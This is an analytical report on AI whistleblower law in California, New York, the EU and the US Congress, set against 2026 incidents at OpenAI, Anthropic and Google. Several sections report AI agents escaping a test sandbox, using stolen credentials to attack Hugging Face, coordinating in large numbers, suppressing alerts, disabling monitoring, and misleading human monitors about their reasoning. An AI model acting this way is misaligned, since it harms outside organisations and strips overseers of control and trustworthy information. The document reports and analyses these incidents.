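A worker would first complain to the Department of Labor, under the procedure that AIR21 set up for aviation workers, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. AIR21's 90-day limit would apply to that first complaint, so someone who waited a year would probably be too late. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as allowing six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to the court case.

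Grassley tried to pass the bill in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

Other bills in Congress could weaken California's protections. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a package of House bills would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Part of the package would override state laws on how companies build AI models, but that part would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. If SB 53's duties disappeared, employees could no longer report breaches of them. Section 1102.5 would still protect employees in California who reported breaches of the new federal duties, but not those who warned about a danger that broke no law.

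### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It appears to add no whistleblower protection. New York had less need for it because the state's general whistleblower law already covers independent contractors and reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

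Illinois has also protected reports of such dangers since it amended its general law in 2025. Its frontier law may add further protection for AI staff. In both states, employees can also report under the general law when a developer breaches any duty that a frontier law places on it.

### A contractor discovers a skipped test

Suppose a large developer promises in its published framework to test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. A contractor who runs safety tests for the company discovers that staff skipped this test for one model and released the model anyway. The contractor considers four people to tell.

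| Recipient | SB 53, contractor in California | EU rules, contractor in Ireland | S. 1792, if Congress passed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager | No protection | Protected, if the report goes through the company's reporting channel | Protected, if the manager supervises the contractor or can act on the problem |
| A regulator | No protection | Protected | Protected |
| An outside evaluator | No protection | Generally no protection, unless the evaluator runs the company's channel | Probably no protection, unless the company has given the evaluator authority to investigate |
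| A reporter | No protection | Protected only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger or the authorities' failure to act in time | No protection |

The Irish contractor is in the strongest position. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them for systemic risks, so skipping the test is plausibly a breach.

S. 1792 might not protect the contractor even for a report to a regulator. The developer broke a promise that California law enforces, but the bill covers breaches of federal law. The contractor would therefore need reasonable grounds to believe that the company had failed to respond to a substantial danger, and a missing test shows only that nobody has measured the danger. If earlier tests had put the previous model close to the company's limit for biological risks, releasing its successor untested would look much more like a failure to respond.

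The Californian contractor has two possible ways around SB 53's restriction to employees. State law generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise, partly by showing that the work falls outside its usual business. An AI developer may struggle to show this for work testing its own models. The contractor could also tell an employee, who could then make a protected report to the attorney general. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the breach happened and does not have to have seen it. But the company could still drop the contractor for telling the employee.

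An ordinary employee in California could safely tell the manager or the regulator about the broken promise. The state's list of recipients includes neither the outside evaluator nor the journalist, no matter who makes the report.

### How many people should the law protect?

Bullock and Arnold argue that protection places very little burden on companies, because they can comply by not punishing people who report. They note that even commentators who usually oppose regulation, such as Dean Ball and Martin Casado, reacted favourably to SB 53. They also think the law will keep falling behind the technology, as it did with Napster, a music-sharing service that started in 1999. Courts were still settling the legality of its successors in 2005. A law that protects only reports of illegal conduct would leave AI staff unprotected while such questions were unsettled.

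An employee about to lose their job for poor work might misuse these protections by raising a safety concern first, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence of its reasons for the dismissal. Frontier developers can afford lawyers for such disputes, but the federal bill would also apply to companies with ten employees. SB 53's narrow coverage limits this problem but leads to arguments about who is covered.

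In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) observe that almost nobody can prove that a dismissal was retaliation. They want Congress to expand the current proposals, but wider coverage would let more people sue without making retaliation much easier to prove.

Companies also fear for their trade secrets. Both American texts address this by limiting who may receive a report, excluding the press and campaign groups. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. The EU directive also allows workers to reveal trade secrets in reports that meet the directive's conditions.

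Some reports could be dangerous if they leaked, such as one that explains how to get weapon designs out of a model. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public-records requests and requires the attorney general to consider security before sharing them. S. 1792 protects a report to any member of Congress but sets no rules for how the member's office should store it. A secure inbox like the AI Office's would address this better than protecting fewer people. S. 1792 could also improve security, because it protects people who report lapses that might let a foreign government steal a model.

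These concerns justify limiting who may receive a report more than limiting who may make one. A contractor who sends a test result to the attorney general reveals no more than an employee who sends the same result. Excluding contractors from protection therefore does little to keep information secret, and it discourages reports from people the company hired to look for dangers.

### What Anthropic's stock listing changed

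Anthropic's November 2026 listing gave its staff the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for reporting shareholder fraud. They can use it even if they are not covered employees under SB 53 and even if the danger threatens 50 or fewer people.

An employee reporting possible fraud must be able to point to a statement to investors that they reasonably believe is false or misleading. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that Anthropic's registration statement contained more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". As a listed company, Anthropic must keep publishing annual and quarterly reports, which its senior executives have to certify. If a report claimed that Anthropic tested every model for biological risks, an employee who knew of a skipped test could report possible fraud.

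General warnings are harder to challenge, because a company that tells investors its models may be dangerous has not lied to them if one later proves dangerous. But a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened, as the federal appeals court that covers California held in a 2021 case against Alphabet. The employee would also have to reasonably believe that the omission mattered to investors, which is easier to argue for a serious security breach than for a late test.

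The listing may help some contractors' employees as well. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. An employee of a firm that tests Anthropic's models might therefore have a claim if the firm fired them for reporting fraud by Anthropic. The claim would not stop Anthropic from ending its contract with the firm.

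The listing made less difference under Dodd-Frank, which already covered private companies. But a listed company makes many more statements to investors, so there are more possible violations to report. The SEC can also pay a whistleblower 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when the penalties exceed $1 million. Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 offers a reward.

Sarbanes-Oxley requires managers to assess their controls over financial reporting, and requires the board's audit committee to accept anonymous complaints about accounting. These rules do not make Anthropic's safety tests more reliable, and an auditor can currently approve the company's accounts without checking whether anyone ran the biological test. The Korea Times opinion article *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) proposes rules like Sarbanes-Oxley's for critical safety controls, with independent audits.

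The listing also increased the financial consequences of disclosure. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a one per cent fall in the share price would cost shareholders $15 billion, while SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Executives who own shares have a strong reason to fix a danger before the public hears of it, and an equally strong reason to silence the people who found it.

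## OpenAI in 2026: ignored warnings, three dismissals and a state lawsuit

SB 53 had been in force for six months when AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026. OpenAI employees had already warned executives about weak monitoring. That autumn the company dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the breach. California sued OpenAI in November, but under older laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than SB 53.

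| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Months before the breach | Two employees email executives about monitoring during tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack the AI platform Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
| 26 August | The outside evaluator METR publishes its findings |
| 12 September | Sam Altman promises outside evaluators more access |
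| September | California announces an investigation, then serves a subpoena |
| 29 September | The New York Times reports the employees' emails |
| 1 October | The Wall Street Journal reports the three dismissals |
| 8 October | The three researchers publish a letter to OpenAI's leaders |
| 9 October | OpenAI publicly defends the dismissals |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

### The emails to executives

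The two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of the New York Times report, says the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols.

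The Times' reporters saw messages in which the employees raised these worries, so the warning was almost certainly given. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from two anonymous sources. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them, but recognised "a need to move faster". In the comments the paper printed, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange. The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

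Two employees also said that staff had raised concerns about testing for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed these questions or acted too slowly.

Some outside researchers had a similar experience. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, a report from the Objective-See Foundation about a flaw that exposed users' private chats languished until one of the foundation's analysts contacted friends at OpenAI, which then fixed the flaw. Outside researchers can usually threaten to publish if a company does nothing, whereas an employee who makes that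 threat may lose their job.

Even if executives had acted on the emails, the breach might still have happened. The agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar (2026). Better monitoring would not have removed the vulnerability, but it could have alerted OpenAI that its agents had left the test environment. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only after Hugging Face reported it, a delay that fits what the two employees had warned about.

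### The breach and the August reports

An AI agent can work on a task for a long time without a person directing each step. OpenAI was testing its agents in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. The agents escaped, used stolen credentials and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

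OpenAI then let researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records about the attack, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) explains. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by METR, which evaluates the risk that people will lose control of AI systems, reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI's test should have isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

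On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real external accounts and services during the institute's tests. Casar's letter mentions a separate incident identified by Irregular, a company that evaluates OpenAI's models.

METR depended on OpenAI's permission to see the records, whereas a regulator had ordered the outside oversight at Millstone.

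### What officials asked

A coalition of state attorneys general demanded information from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to the company on 10 August and received a reply on 31 August. In a second letter, Casar called the reply insufficient because OpenAI had not released the logs he had asked for (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

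On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI when it had learned that its agents might be using outside websites to coordinate (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Researchers who had studied the agents' hijacking of a German website believed that OpenAI knew about it by June and had cut off access. If they are right, OpenAI had seen a similar problem before the attack on Hugging Face. Blumenthal also asked when the Safety and Security Committee had learned of the breaches, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations. The committee can halt a model's release under terms that California obtained in October 2025, but it cannot act on dangers that nobody reports to it.

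California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had more authority than the letter-writers, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. The office also asked anyone with information to contact it. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

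### Two accounts of the dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in the same week. All three worked on teams that focused on safety or on making models follow human intentions.

In a public note on 9 October, OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described in their letter. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was very forgiving of mistakes made in good faith. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the note at length.

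Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that the only reason he was given was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that nobody had given him details or put anything in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI told him during his exit call that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.

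In their letter, the researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied being the source for an article in The Information about new OpenAI designs that would be harder to monitor. They said Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email and had told an executive. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that they also said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

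Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. People and other programs can check these steps for signs that a model plans to cheat or evade a safeguard. A model that did more of its reasoning in internal numbers instead of readable text would be harder to check. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on an influential paper about monitoring chains of thought, according to a comment in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

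OpenAI's later findings give some support to the researchers' technical concern. Early in October the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. These findings do not explain why OpenAI dismissed the researchers.

Before the dismissals, OpenAI had tolerated strong public criticism from its staff. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and was glad he could say so. Balesni had put the chance that AI would kill all humans above 10 per cent. These posts weaken the theory that OpenAI dismissed the two researchers simply for criticising it, but executives may still have objected when they discussed the same concerns in detail with METR.

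Wang said the three researchers were not the first to leave OpenAI under suspicious circumstances. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, has said the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. thezvi finds his account credible and cites it as a reason to distrust OpenAI's explanation for the three dismissals. His case may justify closer scrutiny, but the three could still have broken a confidentiality rule.

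### What neither side has published

OpenAI's public note leaves out the facts that an outsider would need to judge its finding:

- the specific rules that the researchers broke
- the information they shared, and when they shared it
- the further breach of trust that they did not describe in their letter
- the report or evidence from the internal investigation

The researchers have not published their messages with METR, the materials Balesni edited, or correspondence showing that executives approved their contacts. If Korbak is right that OpenAI gave its reasons only orally, he may have no dismissal letter to publish.

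Both sides may have reasons for silence other than having something to hide. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and it may also not want to reveal the secrets it says the researchers mishandled. The researchers could face a lawsuit if they published confidential messages to clear their names. An independent reviewer bound to secrecy could examine the messages without exposing OpenAI's model designs, but neither OpenAI nor the researchers have announced such a review.

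The researchers said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. An anonymous staff survey, like those at Millstone, could test that claim.

### The letter's requests and OpenAI's answers

The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, including the Safety and Security Committee. Its main recommendations did not include giving the researchers their jobs back. OpenAI told staff that it strongly agreed with those recommendations, according to a memo quoted in a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi reproduces.

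| Request | OpenAI's answer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the September promise to embed third-party safety auditors | It was finalising contracts with assessors and would give details in the coming weeks | What the assessors may see and publish |
| Preserve the ability to monitor frontier models | It agreed that this requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI | Whether it would reject a more capable design that is harder to monitor |
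| Support open dialogue between its researchers and outside safety groups | It encourages debate, and many of its researchers already work with such groups | What a researcher may share |
| Set clear rules on working with outside groups | The public note contains no specific answer | The rules themselves |
| Share the letter widely inside the company | A research leader discussed it in a memo to staff | Whether OpenAI circulated the full letter |

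The first request concerned Altman's promise on 12 September that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. OpenAI had already endorsed independent testing in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which says such assessments help confirm safety claims and protect against blind spots. An assessor working inside the company could see more than one who receives a finished model for testing, including how staff respond to an alarming result.

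Altman's promise was a voluntary commitment. A signed contract could create a binding obligation, because the assessor could enforce it against OpenAI. But the assessor would have little power in a disagreement if OpenAI could end the contract at short notice or veto publication.

The request for clear rules may matter more to employees than the promise of access. An assessor needs staff to explain records, point out missing tests and correct misunderstandings. After the dismissals, cautious employees might answer only the questions they are asked, so the assessor might never find out what else to ask about.

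OpenAI's answer on monitoring is the least specific. A company can support an industry-wide standard and still develop models that are difficult to monitor, at least until its rivals accept the standard too. OpenAI would make a stronger commitment if it specified a test that each model must pass before the company uses it, and who could stop the project if the model failed.

### Would the law protect contact with METR?

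Contact with METR would not be a protected disclosure under SB 53, which protects only reports to the authorities, a superior or certain colleagues. METR's staff were not Korbak's colleagues, even though OpenAI had given METR access to investigate the breach.

Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, has much the same gap. It can protect an employee even when reporting problems is part of their job, so Korbak's role as METR's contact would not disqualify him. But he would be protected only if he had reported a suspected violation of law to someone the statute lists.

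His warnings inside OpenAI give him a stronger argument, if he made them to a superior. Given his team and his work on the Hugging Face investigation, he was plausibly a *covered employee* under SB 53, someone responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. He would also have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe OpenAI's activities posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A warning that a particular model had disabled its monitoring would probably meet that test more easily than a general concern about future designs.

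If the warning qualified as a protected report and Korbak showed that it contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed him anyway. That would pressure the company to produce the evidence it has kept private. The same rules would apply to Balesni and Wang, who would each need to identify their own protected report.

SB 53 would not prohibit the dismissals if OpenAI fired the researchers only for sharing information with METR without permission, but it might if OpenAI used the METR contacts as a pretext to punish them for internal warnings. A judge could also find that both reasons contributed, in which case OpenAI's burden of proof would matter.

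California could close the gap by adding assessors to SB 53's list when a developer has hired them or given them access to its records. The amendment would need to specify what employees may share, because an assessor can also leak trade secrets or instructions for an attack. The change would be more useful if OpenAI carries out its plan to embed assessors, who would then be in regular contact with staff.

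No lawsuit or official inquiry specifically about the dismissals is publicly known. Casar said he would send OpenAI a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The researchers have until about the end of September 2027 to file a retaliation complaint with California's Labor Commissioner, and they could already have filed one that isn't public.

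### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, on 16 November. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* calls the case the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, while assuring the public that it strictly controlled the tests.

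The first claim relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. The state can support the allegation about safeguards by comparing OpenAI's assurances with its test records, and does not have to predict a catastrophe.

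The second claim is that OpenAI's testing created a public nuisance, a harm affecting a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe tests outweighs their social value, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI could answer that tests reveal dangers before a model reaches the public. The court may therefore have to distinguish the value of testing in general from the value of running these tests with weak controls.

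The complaint also describes attacks on other organisations and on OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents were not necessarily successful cyberattacks. Some may have been minor and others severe, so the danger is hard to judge without a description of each one.

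OpenAI and Bonta disagree about how much the company has disclosed. In the complaint, Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. He also pointed to OpenAI's technical reports and stronger safeguards, and said the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab had identified.

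Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems. This supports Pusateri's claim that the problem is widespread, but it does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign its exit agreement, told the Times that OpenAI seemed to have especially poor security, though he thought its rivals were not much better.

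### What California could obtain

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. He also seeks the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation he proves.

If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. That would be 2% of the cost of the $20 million fix in the earlier invented example. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The penalties were that large because the company had made so many deceptive communications.

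An injunction could affect OpenAI more than the penalties. The company says it has strengthened its safeguards since July, but it can change most of them on its own. A court order could make specific safeguards binding and let Bonta return to court if OpenAI violated them. The order would need precise terms, because a judge could more easily enforce a requirement to log every agent's internet connections than a general instruction to test safely.

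The claims remain unproven. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

### The ignored warnings as evidence

The emails to executives could help California prove that OpenAI knew about a weakness before the breach. Bonta alleges in the complaint that the company "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. Executives who had read a warning about poor monitoring would find it harder to say they had merely missed the problem.

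Knowledge can also matter to a public nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld liability against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. The facts differ because OpenAI's tests were internal, but in both cases, lawyers could use documents to show what managers knew when they made a decision.

The opening paragraphs of California's complaint do not mention the two employees' emails. After filing the lawsuit, Bonta wrote in his newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). He did not identify them in the quoted passage, and they could be records of the agents' behaviour rather than warnings from staff.

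The complaint does quote a separate statement about the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", which it attributes to current and former OpenAI employees. That passage does not name the employees or the document they wrote. Because the statement is about the speed of AI development in general, it is weaker evidence about OpenAI's July tests than an email telling an executive that those tests lacked monitoring.

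Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in a separate case on 1 June, alleging that they had ignored warnings from inside and outside the company about ChatGPT's dangers to users (Vásquez, 2026). California could use the Hugging Face emails in a similar way. Its lawyers would need to prove that the emails were genuine and establish who received them and whether they concerned the same models or test environment as the July attack.

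Bonta's account of the subpoenas suggests that OpenAI may have withheld internal messages, and the lawsuit gives him another way to request them. The two employees' account could help him identify relevant dates and recipients. OpenAI could still object that some messages contain legal advice or trade secrets, and a judge could decide which ones it must produce.

### What insiders added

The public learned of the breach on 16 July from Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked, more than two months before the Times reported the employees' emails. Bonta appears to have begun his investigation before that report, so the leak probably did not cause the lawsuit. The figure of more than 80 losses of control came from OpenAI's answers to Bonta, not from an anonymous employee.

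Hugging Face could describe what happened on its own servers, but it could not know what staff had told OpenAI's executives months earlier. That account came from the two employees. If it is correct, the executives were warned about poor monitoring and still chose speed. This could matter to a judge considering whether the company acted responsibly, even though the breach was already public.

Korbak was helping METR, an assessor that OpenAI had invited to investigate, so this work was neither a leak nor, in itself, whistleblowing. METR needed the company's records, and people who could explain them, to work out how many agents took part and how they cooperated. If OpenAI's staff now avoid talking to assessors, the next one may understand less even with the same documents.

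Internal warnings did influence at least one decision at OpenAI. On 28 September the company said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns raised by its researchers. By then, the Hugging Face breach had brought state and congressional scrutiny, so executives had more reason to listen than before July. The decision was still voluntary, and OpenAI could release the model later without a court's permission.

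Bonta is still asking anyone who knows about the case for information, according to the Los Angeles Times. An OpenAI employee who reasonably believed that internal emails revealed a violation of the law could report them to his office and claim protection under section 1102.5.

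## Open letters, resignations and anonymous accounts

Employees can report to California's attorney general, who can sue. Most of the AI workers who made headlines in 2026 instead addressed the public by resigning, signing open letters or speaking anonymously to reporters, and nobody who heard them had a legal duty to respond. Google's staff tried the same kind of pressure over a military contract in 2018 and won a promise that lasted less than seven years.

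### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Gizmodo reported the contract in March 2018. Staff wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel the contract and to adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 3,000 people had signed by the time The New York Times published the letter in April, and about a dozen employees later resigned.

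Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review and was not for offensive use. Leaked emails obtained by The Intercept made the company's position harder to defend. Managers had told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but the emails showed that the sales team expected $15 million, rising to as much as $250 million a year.

On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles. They ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed other military work.

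Google probably decided not to renew the contract because of the protest, since no court or regulator had asked it to and Greene told staff that the backlash had hurt the company. The protest had less effect on the Pentagon, which continued Maven with other contractors. Google had given nobody outside the company the power to enforce its principles, and in February 2025 it deleted the passages on weapons and surveillance. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

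### Public warnings in 2026

The best-known public warnings of 2026 accompanied admissions, a hearing and a delayed release. None led directly to a binding obligation.

| Warning | Result | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, 8 September | A senior colleague agrees with him in public. Coxon testifies to the New York City Council | Admission and hearing |
| The Wall Street Journal reports on GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | OpenAI shelves the planned October release | Delayed release |
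| The Wall Street Journal reports on Gemini's break-ins during a test | Google has disclosed that its models attacked outside systems | Admission |
| David Robinson explains why he left OpenAI, early October | No known change | None |
| Axios reports fears among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, 24 November | Both companies say that they may slow releases | Statement of intent, weaker than a voluntary commitment |
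| Shaya Zarkesh publishes a letter to his former colleagues at Anthropic, 26 November | No known change | None |

The title of the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" refers to slowing the improvement of the most capable models so that safety work can catch up. An open letter can show that many people share a view, which a lone resignation cannot. But signing one doesn't give anyone standing to enforce its requests, and more signatures add little evidence about a particular model unless the signatories describe what they saw.

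### Three resignations

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. His most newsworthy claim, reported in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, was that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press express fear in private. This was first-hand testimony about what colleagues believed, but he named nobody, so outsiders could not check it.

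Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making models act as people intend), then replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). One employee's reply does not commit the company, but it offers some confirmation, because Hubinger had little reason to invent a weakness in his own field.

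Coxon had less evidence that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors. His accusation was based largely on his fear that it would have to cut corners as the race intensified.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. Coxon may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic's own incidents and the attack on Hugging Face had already given Amodei reasons to write it. On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that the companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to Digital Journal's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). The hearing put his views on the public record, but a city council cannot order a company in California to change how it trains models.

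David Robinson, formerly in charge of transparency work within OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in The Atlantic. He argued that the company "has thrived by trial and error", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He cited the Hugging Face attack, which was already public, and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts, who build in several safeguards so that no single failure causes a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* adds that Robinson felt he should have stayed to fight for change but found this nearly impossible at the speed OpenAI was moving, so he resigned.

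Robinson's comparison sets a reasonable goal, but managers at Millstone and Boeing also ignored their engineers. Nuclear power and aviation had regulators that could keep a reactor shut down or an aircraft on the ground. Robinson criticised OpenAI's culture but did not propose a similar power over AI companies.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team and quit around the end of August 2026. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how good intentions could make the company less careful. An employee who thinks Anthropic is safer than its rivals has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and so to accept weaker safety rules when strict ones would slow it down. The employee also has a reason to think badly of OpenAI, because the case for racing against it is weaker if OpenAI is nearly as careful.

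Some of Zarkesh's evidence is easy to check. He points out that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions, much as Google had removed its pledge on weapons. He also credits Anthropic with letting in outside evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving researchers to safety work. Someone who only wanted to damage the company would have had little reason to mention these. His larger claim, that Anthropic's overall effect on the world is hard to justify, depends on what its competitors would have done without it, which no former employee can observe.

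### Anonymous accounts of unreleased models

Axios based its November report on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described unreleased models that concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. They said that keeping the systems under control during tests had become difficult and sometimes impossible. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some of the insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to halt training.

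Named sources support part of this account. OpenAI had already reported that its agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. On 6 October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. These findings make the Axios report more believable, but they do not establish how dangerous the unreleased models are or how many employees share the anonymous sources' fears.

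OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". Because the spokespeople used "could" and "might", neither company committed itself to anything.

According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei announced in late November that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Business Today's account of the Axios report, *'Stop training new models'*, already mentions the delay, so the Axios report did not cause it. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Staff concerns may have contributed, but the company has not described their role.

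Greg Casar, the congressman who had questioned OpenAI about Hugging Face, said in response to Axios that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly. A congressional hearing could also give some of them better legal protection than an interview, because Sarbanes-Oxley can cover what an Anthropic employee tells Congress about suspected shareholder fraud.

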